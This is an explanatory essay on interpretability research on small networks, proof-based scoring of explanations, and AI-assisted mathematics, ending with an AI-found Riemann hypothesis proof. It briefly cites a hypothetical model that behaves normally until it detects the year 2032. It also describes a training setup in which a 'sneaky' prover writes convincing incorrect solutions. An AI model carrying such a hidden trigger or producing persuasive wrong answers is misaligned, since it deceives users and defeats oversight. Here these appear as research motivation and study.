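Benchmark designers seldom know the true mechanism inside a trained network. In a few small networks, researchers have worked out most of the mechanism by using existing mathematics about the network's task. Like other post-hoc explanations, their explanations don't reduce the network's performance, but they take researchers a lot of time and may be possible only where such mathematics exists.

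### Addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), by a team of independent researchers and Berkeley academics, studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

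The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which rise and fall like waves as a increases. It then combines the waves for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

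cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the correct answer.

The method is easy to follow with a modulus of 5, where 3 + 4 gives 2. If k is 1, each number is worth 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which belong to an angle of 144°, or two steps of 72°. These are the scores for all five answers, with a second frequency added:

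| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the scores of wrong answers. This matters more with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answers score 0.998 on any single frequency. Nanda's network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one on one frequency usually scores much lower on others.

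The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A single frequency accounts for most of the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues combined the neurons in the proportions that the output layer uses, the results closely matched the cosines and sines of w(a+b), as the identities require. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions significantly worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. This suggests that the parts the explanation leaves out slightly harmed the predictions.

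The explanation also let the researchers track the five frequencies during training. They found that the wave mechanism formed from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers could not predict when this improvement would happen.

Knowing the mathematics of a task isn't enough to tell which method a network uses for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that some networks do modular addition with a method nicknamed "pizza" instead of the "clock" method above. A single network can also use several methods in parallel.

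### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into a member of the set. When three or more members are combined, how the steps are grouped doesn't affect the result. One member, the identity, leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects also form a group, where combining two means doing one after the other.

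Researchers have trained networks to take two permutations, x and y, and predict their combination, xy. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the wave explanation to these networks using representation theory, which replaces the members of a group with matrices that multiply in the same way as the members combine. According to the paper, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xyz⁻¹, where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z.

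With the simplest matrices for five objects, the trace counts how many objects stay in place. If z is correct, xyz⁻¹ moves nothing and the trace is 5, while a wrong z gives a trace of at most 3. The waves are a special case, because the trace of a matrix that rotates a plane by an angle θ is 2 cos θ.

Stander and colleagues (2023) explained the same kind of network differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset is a block of permutations, such as the 24 that move object 2 to place 4. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a block and is nearly inactive when xy belongs to it. When the neuron is active, it raises the scores of permutations outside the block relative to those inside, so the network finds the answer by elimination.

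Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that every network they examined contained the patterns both teams had described. But these patterns were in individual neurons, and neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team had not worked out how the network multiplies the matrices. The coset account did not specify how strongly a neuron should respond when xy lies outside its block, which affects whether the network gets the right answer.

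Wu and his co-authors, one at the University of Colorado and three independent, noticed that the matrices rearrange a small set of points. For five objects, there are five points, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space. The network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. The neuron for "2 to 4" is inactive if xy takes point 2 to point 4. When it is active, it lowers the score of every answer that takes point 2 to point 4.

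The correct answer receives none of these penalties because the neurons that could lower its score are inactive. A wrong answer maps at least two points to the wrong place and is normally penalized for at least one of them. The answers that map point 2 to point 4 form one of Stander's cosets, and the movement of the points comes from Chughtai's matrices, so the new account includes both earlier ones.

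Chughtai's team had found that networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the more common set can work with five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Stander's team had tested the coset account by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still supported it. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence, so Wu and colleagues turned to mathematical proof.

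### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a method for scoring explanations of how a network works. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input, so the method scores an explanation by the length of the proof, measured in arithmetic operations, and by the accuracy that the proof guarantees. The work received funding from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

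Both numbers are necessary. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short, and trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but neither requires any understanding of the network.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer. If the inputs are 20, 35, 61 and 63, about 92% of the attention goes to 63 and almost all the rest to 61. The head copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so 63 gets the highest score.

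A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. To prove that the network is right on the input 7, 20, 63, 12, it's enough to check simpler inputs that contain the largest number (63), the last number (12) and copies of at most one other. If the network is right on the inputs with 7s and the inputs with 20s, it must also be right on the mixture. The researchers call this proof cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64.

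A still shorter proof, the sub-cubic one, also uses the fact that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on which number comes last. It treats all the much smaller numbers together and assumes the worst about them. These are the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | About 34 million | 95.3% |
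| Sub-cubic | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and guarantees only 4.6 points less, which is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what the network does. The proof in the last row takes the worst case for different parts of the network separately, even when those parts depend on the same input number. The same number can then count as 5 in one part and 40 in another, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

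Proofs of similar length gave tighter guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern, so the score reflects faithfulness as well as simplicity.

### Structureless noise

Even the best sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy almost 30 percentage points below the true accuracy. This is partly because of structureless noise, meaning small parts of the network with no known pattern. The noise does little harm when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for the worst way it could combine.

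Suppose a hundred errors of 0.01 each affect an answer's score. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost certainly choose it, but the proof can't guarantee that.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention pattern. One simple component was about 620 times as large as the next, so a simplified version of the pattern was very accurate. To save operations, they tried simplifying each of the matrices that produce the pattern before multiplying them. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem is likely to get worse in deeper networks.

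### What the proofs decided

Wu and colleagues used such proofs to compare explanations of the permutation networks. Their program first builds an ideal network that does exactly what an explanation describes. With the new explanation, the symmetry of the group lets the program check this ideal network on one pair of permutations instead of all 14,400. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the correct answer's lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right.

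The team trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Brute force took 2.2 seconds per network and found an average accuracy of 100%. Proofs based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix account also gave no useful guarantee by itself, because it didn't explain the multiplication step.

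These results favour the new account for some networks, but its guarantee was also 0% for about half of the 100 networks. When the researchers inspected that half, they found that many lacked neurons for some pairs of points or combined the points inconsistently. The failed proofs helped them find networks they didn't understand, even though all 100 could do the task.

The coset account is better described as incomplete than refuted, because a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu's team had to turn the account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict.

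### Predicting a network's behaviour without running it

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume typical noise. The Alignment Research Center has been developing such estimates. In *Competing with sampling*, a report on its work in 2025, the center set the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation.

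The main reason is that sampling can miss rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing the disaster once would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability with a million inputs and multiply the results.

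The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the main rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, a mechanistic estimate may count those hundred, but it needs a reason from the network's structure to conclude that the network usually outputs 1.

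In 2026 the Center reached its goal for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers networks with random weights and many neurons in each layer. Its method tracks statistics of neuron activity from layer to layer instead of running any inputs. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative values into zero, its average output is 0.40. Sampling would typically need about 3,400 inputs to get within 0.01 of this figure. Neurons' outputs are related, so the method also tracks correlations and more complicated relationships among them.

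According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its best estimation methods were sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the operations, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised them for hardware. The contest platform AIcrowd, which is running a competition with the Center to improve the methods, says they break down as networks get deeper.

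Random networks also haven't learned anything, so these results don't show that the method can explain learned behaviour. Training can create complicated relationships that the method ignores. The Center hopes to track them by following the network through training, but it has not yet found a general way to do so.

### Second-largest numbers and 432 parameters

Even tiny trained networks have turned out to be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Center has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

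The smallest of these networks takes two numbers and has ten parameters. The Center's researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, and the network follows a simple linear formula in each. It is always right in four of them. In the other two, it gives the two numbers weights that agree to about one part in 2,048, so it can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

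The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method soon becomes impractical. For a network with three inputs and 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This approach performed roughly as well as sampling, and the researchers think they more or less understand the network.

The next network they studied closely has ten inputs, 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out the approximate roles of five neurons. Some of these compute the largest number in the list when one entry is left out. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving 9 out of the list 3, 9, 7 makes 7 the largest. But most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and the errors in the researchers' approximations grow as the neurons get more complicated. They couldn't turn this partial explanation into an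 accuracy estimate that competes with sampling. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted.

The researchers also used what they had learned to build networks by hand, and these did better than the trained ones:

| Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 99.99% | 100% |
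| 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

The hand-built network for ten numbers has 22 neurons instead of 16, so that comparison is between networks of different sizes. Still, interpretability didn't reduce accuracy on this task. The trained network is hard to read because training found a complicated solution, although the task doesn't require one.

### Tasks without known mathematics

One objection is that researchers chose these tasks because they already had the mathematics to describe them. Nanda's team could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians had long used them to study modular arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable theory of irony or good advice. The team acknowledges that its measures are specific to small networks on one task and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

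This is a good reason not to expect the same methods to explain a whole language model. The 432-parameter network makes the problem look worse, because it is still unexplained even though the mathematics of its task is trivial. But explaining part of a network doesn't always require a complete theory of its task. OpenAI's researchers needed no advanced mathematics to work out how a sparse model closes strings in computer code, though code has much stricter rules than ordinary language.

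Another response is to develop a theory of learning that would not depend on the task. Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is one candidate. It uses algebraic geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

For example, take two models that each have two weights, p and q, between −1 and 1. The loss is p² + q² in the first model and (pq)² in the second. In the first, the loss is low only when both weights are close to zero, and about 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. In the second, the loss is low when either weight is close to zero, and the share is about 5.6%. This share is like the size of a Rashomon set, but it counts settings of the weights instead of models.

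As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the share of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for the first model and ½ for the second. Watanabe proved that, with n training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n.

A solution that many settings can produce has a low λ, so it may beat a slightly more accurate one when data are scarce, but accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows.

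Nanda's team could track the change from memorising to adding only because they already knew the five frequencies. Supporters of singular learning theory hope to detect such changes from the learning coefficient, without knowing the solution first. That would help with language, where nobody knows what to look for. But the coefficient measures how many combinations of parameter values produce a solution, so researchers would still have to work out what the solution computes. In addition, Watanabe's theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible combinations, while developers train networks by adjusting one combination step by step.

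The Alignment Research Center is also trying to develop new theory, but it doesn't expect people to understand the explanations that result. It thinks an explanation of a large network could be as long and hard to read as the network itself, and wants an algorithm to use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour. This approach doesn't require a human theory of language, but it gives up on interpretability in the usual sense. A regulator might get a reliable estimate of how often a model fails without being able to understand why.

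Even then, the algorithm would need facts about the world that no one can deduce from a network's weights, such as how often people ask for help with homework. The Center proposes to learn such facts from samples and to reserve mechanistic analysis for the model, but says it has spent little time on the problem. Cryptography may pose another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying the finished network would not be enough, which is another reason the Center wants to follow the training process.

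In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director argues for continuing the work. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they found in a computation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the term "no coincidence principle" for the expectation that they will find such explanations. Language models are an exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but no one can derive that rate from its weights.

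The director thinks such explanations very probably exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The difficulty of finding them matters more in practice, because an explanation that takes a million times as much computation as training would be useless to a developer. The director puts the Center's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.

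## Mathematics done by AI: solving problems and understanding them

Group theory helped researchers explain small networks, and some people have hoped that mathematicians' use of AI will in turn push developers to make it easier to understand. Several speakers discussed this at a workshop on AI and mathematics held by the US National Academies in June 2023. According to the published proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), Alhussein Fawzi of Google DeepMind described a tension between performance and interpretability. Mathematicians want to know how a solution works, but most major advances in machine learning came from improving performance. He suggested that because mathematicians care so much about interpretability, work on AI for mathematics might make machine-learning models more interpretable in general.

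According to the National Academies, Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought mathematics could be a testbed for interpretability, partly because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as insight. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University was less confident that anyone had good reason to do the work. He thought neither companies, where corporate interests drive research, nor universities, which reward specialisation, were a perfect fit for building such tools. Mathematicians and computer scientists spend a lot of time on these tools before they get any credit.

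Mathematics is a convenient testbed because researchers can check a model's answers against known correct ones. François Charton of Meta AI trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 2 for 10 and 32. With the numbers written in base 30, it was right 94.6% of the time after 450 million examples. But when Charton examined its mistakes, according to the National Academies, he found that it was right in certain cases and consistently wrong in others. Its accuracy also depended on the base. In base 30, the last digit of a number shows whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a network can get many answers right without a general method.

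His experiment was about understanding a network, but mathematicians who use AI are usually more interested in understanding its results. A person can follow a proof line by line without knowing how a network produced it.

### A messy graph

Adam Wagner of Worcester Polytechnic Institute used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good results, to look for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Wagner's network builds a graph by accepting or rejecting each possible line in turn. The closer the finished graph comes to violating the conjecture, the higher the reward.

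Paul Erdős made one of the conjectures in 1962. Suppose any two guests at a very large party are either friends or strangers. If a coin toss decides which for each pair, the six pairs in a group of four are all friends or all strangers with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of friendships could make the share of such groups noticeably lower than 1/32. Wagner and his colleague Gwenaël Joret found a counterexample with the network's help, but it was so complicated that they learned only that the conjecture was false. Andrew Thomason had already refuted the conjecture in 1989, and Wagner said Thomason's work offered far more insight.

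In another case, the network failed to find a counterexample, but its best graph was more useful. The conjecture was that the sum of two properties of a graph is always positive, and this graph had a sum of about 0.4. A mathematician could easily see how to change it into a counterexample. The reward measured only how close a graph came to violating the conjecture, so it was a poor measure of how much people would learn from the graph.

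### A theorem about knots

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to find a relationship that mathematicians could then prove. The team came from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Some descriptions of knots are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the loop, measured in a particular curved geometry. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that can be calculated from a drawing of the knot. Few people expected the two kinds of description to be closely related.

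The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the measurements were related. They then calculated how much small changes in each input affected the network's predictions. Three inputs mattered far more than the rest, and all of them describe the shape of the region right next to the knot. Two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and the third is a real number λ.

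The mathematicians combined these into a single quantity, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 20 and μ is 1 + 2i, for example, λ/μ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. The signature is usually close to half the slope, so here it should be about 2. The first formula they proposed for the size of the error turned out to have counterexamples. They corrected it and proved that, for some constant c,

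|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where r measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes.

They could understand this result because every input already had a mathematical meaning, like a column in a bank's data, and only a few inputs mattered. Sensitivity to an input is a weak explanation of a network by itself, because it doesn't show how the network combines the three numbers. It was enough here because it helped experts decide where to look, and their proof doesn't depend on the network being right or on the sensitivities describing it accurately. Breiman had used a random forest in much the same way to find a one-variable formula for hepatitis.

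### Programs that people could read

Fawzi and Ellenberg later worked together on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of the problems they applied it to resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values each, so there are 81 cards. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when there are more features.

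With eight features, there are 6,561 cards. FunSearch has a language model write a short function that gives every card a priority, rather than list the cards in a good collection directly. A fixed program then goes through the cards in order of priority, adding each one that doesn't complete a set. The system scores the function by the size of the collection, keeps the best functions, and shows some of them to the language model as examples to improve on. FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards, while the previous record was 496.

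A list of 512 cards would have proved the same record, but a person would have had to search it for a pattern. A program too short to store the whole list has to use some pattern. In a related problem, the researchers read one of the programs and noticed that it treated certain groups of features the same way. They searched only for solutions with this symmetry and found better ones than before. Readability therefore improved performance, as Rudin says it did in the New York power grid project.

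FunSearch and Wagner's network both search for objects with a high score, so they differ in readability mainly because of the form of their output. FunSearch's approach works only if a good solution has a pattern that fits into a short program. It also leaves the language model that wrote the programs as much of a black box as before.

### The cost of solutions that people can check

Much of the mathematics that language models produce is written reasoning, where the relevant property is legibility, or how easily a person can follow and check a solution. Legibility differs from faithfulness, because a solution can be clear and correct even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

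In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured the legibility of AI solutions to school mathematics problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

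To keep the solutions legible, the researchers trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, writes the solutions and has to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it tries to write incorrect ones that do. The reward depends on how a solution's score from the verifier compares with the average for that problem. These scores are invented:

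| Solution | Score compared with average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Either | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones, so it learns to detect subtler mistakes. The helpful prover must then write solutions in which even a weak reader could find any error.

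The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people got better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, it was considerably more accurate than before the training, and its solutions were just as legible. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

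The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range led to weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were also hard to read, probably in part because a strong verifier can check solutions that aren't written clearly.

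Kirchner and colleagues warn that their result may exaggerate the trade-off, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite its solution.

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried this with much smaller models. These are their results on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

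| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with a method like OpenAI's | 22.3% |

The translator almost always kept the solver's answer, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy disappeared. This is good evidence that most of the loss came from making one text serve two purposes, though Kim and Lee point out that their version of the older method also didn't let the model reason before writing its solution. They observed that the translated solutions were shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

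Like other post-hoc explanations, a translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer. The translator is rewarded for keeping the answer and for the verifier's score, but not for describing the solver's reasoning. This may not matter for a school problem, because a solution's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the solver's method would also work on the next problem.

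### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

By 2026, AI was solving research problems, and mathematicians worried that their understanding was falling behind. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint protest, as reported in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The text is in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on the blog of one of the winners (Tao, 2026).

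The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that solving famous problems used to be a "tool and proxy" for insight because people could solve them only by developing new ideas, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. If companies treat the number of solved problems as a benchmark, they can raise that number without producing the insight, and rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists conclude that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

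Researchers have raised the same objection against interpretability benchmarks. Tao (2026) had developed the argument a few weeks earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Before a proof is fully useful, he argues, someone has to find it, check it, explain it clearly, and get other mathematicians to absorb it, and finally it has to reach the textbooks. If AI speeds up the first steps much more than the later ones, correct proofs will accumulate faster than people can understand them.

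Tao also thinks a proof can be too easy to read. When people write proofs, the difficult parts often show signs of effort, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI-written proofs may lack these signs, so that easy and hard steps read equally smoothly. If he is right, legibility in OpenAI's sense is only part of what mathematicians want. The people in OpenAI's experiment had to judge solutions in 45 seconds, and nobody tested what they had learned.

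An AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how large the difference can be between checking a result and understanding it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample uses polynomials of degree seven in three variables. Three such polynomials have 360 coefficients to choose, and for the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero.

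*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), an essay on AI-generated science, reports that Tao could check the counterexample with a brief calculation but thought it very unlikely that a blind search had found it. He later rebuilt it from products of simpler polynomials, discussing the problem with a chatbot along the way. According to the essay, this explained most of the surprising cancellations, though one still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. Unlike with Wagner's messy graph, people learned something from this counterexample, but only after someone had worked on it.

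Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. He thinks groups of mathematicians can interpret what AI produces, as they do with difficult human work.

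His examples show that mathematicians can accept results that no individual fully understands. They are weaker evidence that understanding will keep up, because the classification took decades and many people understood parts of it as it grew.

### A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ten weeks after the declaration, mathematicians received a much harder test of these arguments. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

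ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, every zero has a real part of exactly ½. If this is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate would be wrong by not much more than a million, the square root of a trillion.

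On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026) checked the code at the University of Waterloo and describes the process in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files passed, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Because a computer can confirm only that the code proves the theorem as written, Rubinstein also explains why that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis.

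The hypothesis is true, but at first hardly anyone could say why. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the code, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he did not yet fully understand the argument.

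Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a blog post he wrote as Persiflage (2026), he argued that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. He thought Alpöge had found a proof that everyone could now try to read, and that "the work on RH can begin".

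### What mathematicians have learned from the proof

Within days, mathematicians had worked out the overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well:

1. The hard part gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime numbers. The limit grows only slightly faster than √x, and it holds throughout very long ranges, such as from a million to a billion, with further ranges as far out as anyone likes.
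2. A zero with a real part above ½ would break this limit. If the real part were 0.6, the zero would add a wave to the sum that grows roughly like x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is already a hundred times √x.
3. The zeros are symmetric about ½, so a zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. Since there are none above ½, there can be none below it.

Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step. It uses elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have long studied in other parts of number theory, and chains of about √x operations called theta lifts. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large themselves. These two properties conflict. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰, for example, is either zero or at least about a million in size. The proof derives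 the estimate from a much more elaborate conflict of this kind.

Human readers do not yet fully understand this step. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate. It reduces the estimate to 13 further statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for that proof.

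Opinions on how much the proof explains are therefore provisional. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March, before the proof, that people prize such problems because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The link between prime numbers and long chains of theta lifts looks like such a connection. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which researchers recognised many familiar ideas. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was a combination of existing techniques.

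Others were more critical. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release garbled, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. These judgements concern the original code, and none of these mathematicians seems to claim that the proof can't be understood. They also support Ellenberg's premise to some extent. Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published, but both sides thought the explanation was still missing.

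### Whether AI can supply the explanation

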